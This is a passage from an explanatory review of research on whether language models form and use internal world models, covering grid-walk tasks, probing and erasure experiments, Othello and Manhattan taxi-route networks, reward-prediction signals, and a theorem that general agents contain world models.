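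In the next task, the prompt gave the walk and then pairs of words that followed an unstated rule, such as moving two squares down the grid. The model had to apply the rule to a new word. The words' positions on the grid were arbitrary, so their usual meanings didn't help.

On the 4×4 grid, the open models got about 40% right for both the one-step and the two-step rule, and these were among their better results. Even this is weak evidence that they used a map. For one-step rules, a model could do reasonably well by naming any neighbour it had seen in the walk:

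| Layout | Score from guessing a neighbour |
|---|---|
| Line of 16 words | 53.3% |
| Line of 25 words | 52.1% |
| 4×4 grid | 33.3% |
| 5×5 grid | 31.2% |

The two-step rule on the 4×4 grid has a different shortcut. Each word appears in only one possible pair, and the six example pairs use 12 of the 16 words. The question uses a 13th, which leaves three possible answers. A model that eliminated the used words and guessed among the rest would score 33% without a map of the grid.

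The models did much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. Some then scored above 75% on the 4×4 grid with both rules, so they could learn the rule from the examples when they had a usable map. Without the coordinates, the models may have done worse because their map was weaker in the example pairs, where they needed it. Their hidden states reflected the grid less faithfully for words in those pairs than for the same words in the walk.

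Reasoning models can work around this by writing the map out. Lepori and colleagues gave GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash walks of 1,500 words. These models generally did better than the open ones on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models scored close to 100% when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they too could learn the rule. They could often describe the hidden layout as a grid of the right size, though the scoring didn't cover whether the words were in the right places. Telling the reasoning models the grid's size improved their answers but didn't make them perfect.

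Written reasoning didn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with its reasoning switched off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do worse when limited to 128 tokens. Lepori and colleagues suggest that Flash may have had a usable internal map that its faulty written reasoning displaced, but they call this speculative.

### Demonstrations from other worlds

A model might have a usable map but not use it unless the prompt shows that the question requires it. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding solved examples of the whole task. Each demonstration had its own walk, example pairs, question and answer. The words were names of fruit, arranged differently in each demonstration, so a model couldn't copy an earlier answer.

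They used the two-step rule on five layouts, including a triangular grid and one whose edges wrapped around, with between 0 and 32 demonstrations. Accuracy rose as demonstrations were added in all nine models, from seven families, and the gains gradually levelled off. Even demonstrations from other layouts helped. Demonstrations that contained only the walks, or only the example pairs, helped much less.

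The map itself didn't improve with demonstrations. Matsutani and colleagues trained probes to judge from two words' hidden states whether the words were neighbours. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random pair of neighbours as closer than a random pair of non-neighbours, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the score on the 4×4 grid was 0.78 with no demonstrations and 0.76 with 16.

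The map's location in the hidden states changed, but the words kept roughly the same positions relative to each other. Each hidden state in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 numbers, which the probe reduces to two coordinates. The two directions it reads form a plane within the larger space. Matsutani and colleagues measured how far the planes from different prompts overlapped, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). In the last layer, the overlap was only 0.19 between prompts with no demonstrations and those with 16, but 0.88 between those with 16 and those with 32.

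This might matter because the rest of the network may read some planes better than others. To test whether the predictions depended on the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased the map's plane from the hidden states of the words in the final walk. They then trained a new probe to find what remained of the map, erased that too, and repeated this up to 20 times. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions, changing the hidden states by the same amount.

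These are the approximate reductions in the probability of the correct answer for Qwen3-4B on the 4×4 grid, converted from average changes in log probability:

| What they erased | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The map | 11% | 10% |
| Random directions | 20% | 5% |

With demonstrations, erasing the map did more damage than the control. But erasing the map did about as much damage as it had without demonstrations, and the comparison shifted because the control did less damage.

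The other results are similar. Across three Qwen3 models and five layouts, adding demonstrations increased the damage from erasing the map relative to the control in all 15 comparisons, and 12 of the increases were statistically significant. The absolute damage from erasing the map increased in only eight comparisons, while the damage from the control fell in all 15. Erasing the map was more harmful than the control in one comparison without demonstrations and in nine with 16 demonstrations. This is some evidence that demonstrations make a model rely more on its map, but the relative increases overstate it because they partly reflect the control becoming less harmful.

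The erasure was also incomplete. After 20 rounds, a new probe in the same middle layer of Qwen3-4B still scored about 0.7, so the network may still have used what was left.

Elimination probably explains much of the improvement in accuracy. The demonstrations repeatedly show that the answer is a word the example pairs haven't used. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the final walk, which destroys the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models were almost as accurate as before.

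The shuffle clearly affected three closed models from 2026: GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. They had to answer in at most 16 tokens, with reasoning switched off or set to low. GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 demonstrations. When the closed models chose one of the three words left after elimination, they were right much more than a third of the time, so they must have used information about neighbours from the walk.

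The closed models' answers are the best sign that a model used the map, but nobody outside the companies can probe those models' hidden states. Researchers can probe the open models, which mostly seem to have eliminated words instead.

Matsutani and colleagues also tried demonstrations on more practical tasks, with versions of Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. Performance improved on all of them:

- In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the earlier benchmarks of static puzzles, the demonstrations were solved puzzles with other rules. The models rarely solved a puzzle exactly, so the score was the share of cells with the right colour. Copying the input unchanged would score 51% and 57% on the two benchmarks.
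- In Mind2Web, the model had to choose the next action on a website. The test covered 177 tasks on websites that didn't appear in the demonstrations.
- In Othello, the prompt listed between 8 and 52 moves without naming the game, and the model had to give a legal next move. A random empty square would be legal 41% of the time.

These results show that demonstrations from other worlds are useful more widely, but not that they work by making a map easier to use. Matsutani and colleagues didn't erase any representations in these tasks. Demonstrations can also teach the answer format, or a shortcut such as always choosing an empty square in Othello. (These were general models reading a few games in a prompt, unlike the networks that other researchers have trained on Othello records.)

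Planning requires more than a usable map. Matsutani and colleagues define a world model by its static structure and leave out how the world changes. A planner could use such a map to compare routes, but naming the word two squares away doesn't require comparing routes.

### Signals of reward

The walks contained no rewards. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3 70B while it learned from rewards in its prompt. They were looking for the reward-prediction error, the difference between how well things turned out and how well the learner expected them to turn out:

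δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, Q(s, a) is the stored value of the action just taken, max Q(s′, a) is the value of the best action in the next state, and γ makes later rewards count for less. A learner that updates its stored values with this error is called a Q-learner.

Suppose the action "Left" has a value of 0.5 and leads to a room with no reward, but the best action in that room is worth 0.9. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. The value of "Left" therefore rises even though the action has never directly earned a reward. This is still model-free learning because the learner doesn't predict where its actions lead.

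Demircan and colleagues used a simpler version of the two-step task in which each action always led to the same place. Llama 3 70B often learned the best route within 30 rounds, while the 8B version did no better than chance. They broke down the larger model's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each hidden state as a combination of features, most of which are zero. One feature in the 34th layer correlated at 0.58 with the reward-prediction error of a simulated Q-learner.

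Setting this feature to zero made Llama earn less and choose less like a Q-learner. Removing a feature unrelated to the error didn't make its choices less like a Q-learner's. The error signal therefore played some part in how the model adapted.

It is less clear that Llama was a model-free learner. Its choices fit Q-learning better than a rule based only on immediate rewards or one that repeated frequent choices, but the comparison didn't include a planner. In a game with fixed rules, a planner and a Q-learner soon make the same choices.

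Another of their experiments is more informative because it compared two ways of representing how words are connected. Llama read a random walk through three connected clusters of words, with no rewards. Its features correlated more strongly with a successor representation, which stores the places a learner can expect to reach, than with a table of single steps (0.62 versus 0.49). Removing the feature that best matched the corresponding prediction error lowered Llama's accuracy in predicting the next word from 24.3% to 18.9%.

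If Llama chose actions with a successor representation, it would fall between a habit learner and a planner. But something like a successor representation could also arise from mixing each word with the words before it, which is the simple explanation for Park's grid.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for a similar signal in a model's reasoning. The researchers split the reasoning into paragraphs and had the model finish its answer several times from the end of each one to estimate the chance of a correct answer at that point. They trained a probe to predict the change in this chance from the hidden states. For example, if a paragraph raised the chance from 30% to 80%, the error would be +0.5 with γ at 1.

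The probe's training data included only paragraphs that changed the expected result by more than 0.3, so it may be less reliable for small changes. The signal concerns the model's progress on a problem rather than rewards it has received in the prompt. A planner could use this signal to abandon an unpromising line of reasoning, but a probe alone can't show whether a model does so.

### Words chosen in advance

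Most of the evidence that networks look ahead comes from ordinary writing. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented rhymes before it wrote the line. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Like Nainani and colleagues, they count an early representation as planning only if it both makes the model write the planned word (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning).

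The second requirement excludes many apparent cases. For instance, a network may already represent "Austin" after reading "The capital of Texas". But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so that representation doesn't affect the choice of "is".

The simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to write "an" before the noun that requires it. The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of such cases, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

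Before the larger model wrote "a" or "an", it had active features for "accountant". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly favoured "a", strengthening its planning features to five times their usual level made "an" much more likely. This is good evidence that the network uses a word it hasn't yet written, though the article usually comes just before that word.

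Couplets require the network to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines, and the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time. The models often identified a rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom used it to shape the rest of the line. *What's the plan?* reports more positive results from adding a vector to the hidden states at the end of the first line, which steered even smaller models towards a different rhyme and changed the words leading up to it.

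The difference may come from the steering. A network can adjust its writing to a goal that researchers planted even if it doesn't set such goals in its ordinary work. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in prose, where steering models towards a chosen word produced some forward and backward planning. Both increased with model size, and forward planning developed faster. In Ma and Rui's experiment, only Gemma-3-27B switched to a substituted rhyme, which also suggests that a rhyme researchers can read from the network often doesn't control the line.

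Larger frontier models may therefore plan further ahead within the network, but the trend in small models isn't enough to tell how far ahead. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two early rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", are the closest any of these studies comes to finding that a model compares options. But the experiment doesn't show that the network predicted how each line would turn out and chose the better one.

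## Whether competent behaviour requires a world model

Researchers can study a network's internals only if they have access to them, which rules out most of the best models. A general argument wouldn't need that access. It might show that any system that behaves well enough must have a world model, or that good behaviour doesn't require one. There are serious arguments for both positions.

### The case for shallow heuristics

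Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, describe the worry that language models perform well by memorising "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process behind the text. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many local rules, each reliable only in certain situations, can together predict very well in familiar cases.
2. Training rewards accurate prediction, however the network achieves it.
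3. So accurate prediction, and any success based on it, doesn't imply that the network has a world model.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of the first premise. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the whole board is full. A move is illegal only if the chosen column is already full. If each column can hold 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

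They also prove that if a model correctly identifies every legal next step after every possible sequence, it must have recovered the rules. The first premise therefore depends on the small gap between nearly perfect and perfect prediction.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is modest. Kambhampati's view of successful models as retrievers suggests that they lack world models, but that stronger conclusion also requires assuming that training finds local rules more easily than it finds a world model. Researchers have tested this assumption by training networks on small worlds whose rules the researchers know completely.

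### Othello

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network to continue lists of Othello moves with legal moves, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board. After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained the network again. The error rate was then 0.02%.

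A two-layer probe could classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activity, with an error rate of 1.7% in the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network. Li and colleagues also altered the network's activity so that the probe classified one square as a different colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using its representation of the board.

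A simpler, linear probe had failed on at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) attributes this to the network encoding each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes can read that encoding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further support from seven kinds of model, including Llama 2 and Mistral.

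Other researchers examined how such a network works out the board and found that it uses "bags of heuristics", the term used in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). For example, one rule might mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's whenever the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The rule is sometimes wrong, but other rules can correct its errors.

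These findings are compatible because the network can use hundreds of local rules to work out the state of the board, then use that state to predict legal moves. So evidence that a network uses heuristics isn't evidence against a world model, because the heuristics may produce one.

The board representation may still be tied closely to the training task. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the whole board, the networks often produced a board with some wrong squares but exactly the right legal moves. They seem to have kept mainly what they needed to predict the next move. Still, learning to predict moves helped with other tasks too. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained to identify which colour had more discs was right 96% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, compared with 75% if it had not.

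### Taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third from random walks.

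All three networks almost always chose a legal next turn, and the first also found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. The researchers then used a stricter test. When two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the same continuations are legal from there, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same ones after either route. They scored this consistency from 0 to 1. In another test, they replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

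| Training routes | Consistency score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest after random changes | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

A single detour was probably enough to make the first network fail. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes would have none, which is close to the 69% the network completed.

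The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. The maps contained impossible streets. Some were labelled north-west but ran east, and many would need flyovers. When they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

The incoherent map shown in most detail comes from the network trained on random walks, which still handled detours very well. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always make behaviour fragile. The networks that failed on detours were trained only on efficient routes, so their training data had no examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

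The same pattern appears in Othello. Networks trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced random moves, while those trained on championship games failed immediately. This qualifies the second premise, because what a network must learn in order to predict well depends on its training data, and expert games leave out most possible lines of play.

The taxi networks learned the streets through training but had to work out their current position from the directions in the prompt. Detours disrupted this simple form of in-context adaptation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in general language models using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but it scored only 0.21 for consistency when two different sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible. It could therefore solve the puzzles without consistently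 tracking what the clues allowed.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler predicted planets' positions very well by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn such a law. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions.

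The researchers then trained the model further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet and searched for a formula that matched its new predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers used predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

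The network hadn't learned gravity in a form it could reuse. But it could still have had a world model without gravity, as Kepler did, because predicting orbits doesn't require calculating forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, describes the reason for the failure as unclear and looks for built-in assumptions that would lead a network to Newton's account.

A smaller experiment bears directly on in-context adaptation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, without telling the models that these ten values were forces. The models had to supply the values for the other moments, and most of their answers were poor.

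In the researchers' printed example, the planet is 27.0 units from the sun when the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵, and 25.6 units away at the end. A model applying the inverse-square law would predict a force of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ there. The force changes so slowly that joining the known points with straight lines should also work fairly well. Poor answers on such a task may reflect difficulty in writing out 450 numbers accurately as much as difficulty with physics.

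### Planners that know the rules but miss the goal

The studies so far test whether a network has a world model, but a network can have one and still plan badly. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) show this in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, using versions of Gemma 2 9B that they trained further on plans for Blocksworld and a simple delivery problem. Some versions learned from efficient plans and others from random walks, where the goal was wherever the walk had ended. All of them solved nearly every new problem of the size they had trained on.

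The researchers measured how well the models had learned the rules by stopping each plan at a random step and checking whether the model gave every legal action a higher probability than every illegal one. Models trained on random walks did so about 81% of the time, compared with 9% for those trained on efficient plans.

When Blocksworld problems had 6 to 10 blocks instead of 3 to 5, however, the models trained on random walks never reached the goal, although more than half of their plans contained only legal actions. Those trained on efficient plans reached it 59% of the time with six blocks and 6% with ten. The random walks were at most five actions long, so the models trained on them had little practice at reaching distant goals.

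Probes could still distinguish legal from illegal actions on the larger problems, even in models whose output probabilities no longer did. Emami and colleagues didn't test whether the models used this information, so it may not have affected their outputs.

A network can also learn to look ahead without anyone programming it to. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in the chess program Leela represents good future moves, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends on those representations. The evidence as a whole supports the modest conclusion that a network can succeed with only heuristics, but not the stronger conclusion that successful networks generally have nothing more.

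### A theorem in the other direction

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other
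- the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal
- for every goal made of up to n successive steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance

The number δ is the agent's failure rate, so δ = 0 means perfect play. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

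|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.25 for goals of ten steps, 0.07 for 100 steps and 0.02 for 1,000. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if its goals take enough steps. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be large compared with a very small P.

The proof extracts these probabilities from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose door A in a lobby leads to room 1 with an unknown probability and otherwise to room 2, and the agent can always return to the lobby. The agent has to go through door A ten times. To succeed, it must reach room 1 at most r times if it starts by ringing a bell, or more than r times if it starts by clapping.

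A perfect player starts with whichever action gives the better chance. If the true probability is 0.7, its choices are:

| r | Chance of success after ringing | Chance of success after clapping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Clap |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Clap |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Ring |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Ring |

The switch from clapping to ringing at r = 7 means the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More trips through the door would narrow the range, and asking the same questions about every other action would recover the rest of the rules. An imperfect player may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

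The method doesn't work for an agent that pursues only immediate goals. To reach room 1 now, such an agent only has to know which door is more likely to lead there. It would choose door A whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.4 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the probabilities from such agents' choices. These agents may still have a world model, but their success doesn't require one.

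In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked on trained agents that failed completely at some goals, provided they did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do, and to environments the agent can't fully see. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) also covers partly hidden environments, as long as the agent can start again.

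Richens and colleagues say their proof shows only that the agent's choices encode a world model, which the agent may not use to plan. The conference version is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" would be more accurate than "need". A table listing the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything.

### What the theorem implies for games

Most of the game experiments can't show that a model meets the theorem's conditions. A player can do well in ordinary bandits, and in rock-paper-scissors against fixed-rule bots, without planning several steps ahead, so both resemble the case of immediate goals. ARC-AGI-3 does require long sequences of actions, but each level has one goal. To apply the theorem, researchers would have to let a model learn a game and then give it many different goals in that game, including some that take many steps to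 reach.

Even with success on all of those goals, the theorem would show only that the model and its prompt together contain the game's rules. The prompt alone may contain them, because it already records which actions led to which results. The theorem couldn't answer the main question of whether the model used the rules to compare possible actions.

Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier result to argue that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to an environment with changed rules than to pursue new goals under the same rules. This includes knowing which parts of the environment cause changes in others. Knowing that two things usually occur together can be enough until a rule change means they no longer do.

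### Recognising an environment or learning it

A model that predicts a new game well may have learned it from the prompt or recognised it from training. *Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, not the group that studied rock-paper-scissors) calls these environment learning and environment recognition. In environment recognition, the network has stored a separate model of each training environment. It uses the prompt only to estimate which environment it is in, then averages the stored models' predictions, giving more weight to the likelier environments. In environment learning, the network estimates directly from the prompt what tends to follow each action.

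Suppose that in every training game door A led to room 1 either 90% or 10% of the time, and in a new game it does so 60% of the time. A recogniser soon settles on the closer stored model and keeps predicting 90%, however many trips it sees. If a learner counts results instead, its estimate would usually be within 10 percentage points of the true rate after 100 trips through the door, and would continue to improve.

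Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error of each method after T observations. In outline, they are:

recognition error ≤ (an identification error that shrinks like 1/√T) + (the mismatch with the closest known environment)

learning error ≤ √(2 |O| |S| |A| log(4|O| / ε)) / √T

Here |O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions. The second limit holds with probability 1 − ε when T is large enough. The identification error grows with the number of known environments but can't exceed the largest difference between any two of them. The mismatch never shrinks, so a recogniser stops improving in an unfamiliar environment. A learner's error can approach zero, but complicated environments require much more evidence.

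In one study, researchers trained special-purpose networks on simulated mazes and on balancing a pole on a cart. They report that the networks adapted in two ways, by recognising the environment and by learning it. They conclude that training on many simple environments favours learning, while long training on the same environments favours recognition. Both methods need varied training and long prompts. The networks predicted what would happen next, so the results concern world models rather than planning.

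Learning without prior knowledge can be very slow. With 10 fully visible states, 2 actions and ε = 0.05, the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 only after about 270,000 observations. Such bounds are often far too pessimistic, and fixed rules are easier to learn than random ones. Still, a model that masters a new ARC-AGI-3 level in a few dozen actions must be using prior knowledge.

Wang and colleagues' definitions do not easily fit a model that recognises familiar mechanics and learns how a new game combines them. GPT-5.5 kept treating ls20 as Breakout, which is more like the behaviour of a model that relies on recognition and has met a game that matches none it knows.

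A model that learns from its prompt may learn the wrong rule. Suppose the door to the treasure is both red and on the left in every example, but only position determines which door is correct. A model that chooses by colour will do well until it is tested in a building where the red doors are on the right, where it will fail.

*In-Context Adaptation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, finds that transformers trained to predict the next token tend to rely on spurious correlations and reason poorly in new environments. Rearranging the examples in the prompt improved their results considerably. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) also reports a large drop in performance when a misleading feature no longer matches the answer. *Entangled by Design* (2026) finds that models that learn from tables of data in their prompts are misled by correlations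 created by a hidden common cause.

These studies give the model a fixed set of examples, whereas a player in a game can gather more evidence, for example by opening a red door on the right to see whether colour matters. Many language models explored poorly in the bandit experiments. A model that explores poorly can end up with a false world model even if it reasons well from what it has seen.

### When heuristics add up to a world model

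People use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a rule for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. If so, any large enough collection of heuristics is a world model, and the dispute is only about words. The two results about perfect behaviour also support this view, because a system that always predicts or acts correctly must contain the rules in some form.

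The difference between a world model and a collection of heuristics matters in real systems because they are imperfect. A world model can store a fact once and use it in many predictions, whereas a collection of heuristics may spread the same fact over thousands of rules, so correcting one rule leaves the others wrong.

The Manhattan map has about 21 million pairs of starting points and destinations. If a prompt says that one street has closed, a planner with a map will change the routes that used that street and keep the others the same. A collection of heuristics will probably miss some routes that need to change, or change some that don't. The detour experiment didn't test this, because it forced the network off its route without changing the streets.

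Several tests could separate the two:

| Test | With a usable world model | With heuristics for familiar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the same situation in two ways | The same continuations are possible | The history affects what seems possible |
| Set a new goal in a game already learned | Few new experiments are needed | Success depends on how familiar the goal is |
| Change one rule | All the affected choices change, and no others | Only some of the affected choices change |
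| Alter one fact inside the network or in its notes | Later choices fit the altered fact | Many choices stay the same |

The pattern of errors would be more informative than any single failure. A model that plans should make more errors as the calculation gets longer and harder, while a model that relies on heuristic matching should make more errors as the situation gets less familiar, even when the calculation stays the same.

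The last test may be the easiest to run on a model that writes down its rules, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3. Researchers could change one line of its notes, such as the position of a mirror, and check whether all the moves that depend on that line change to match.
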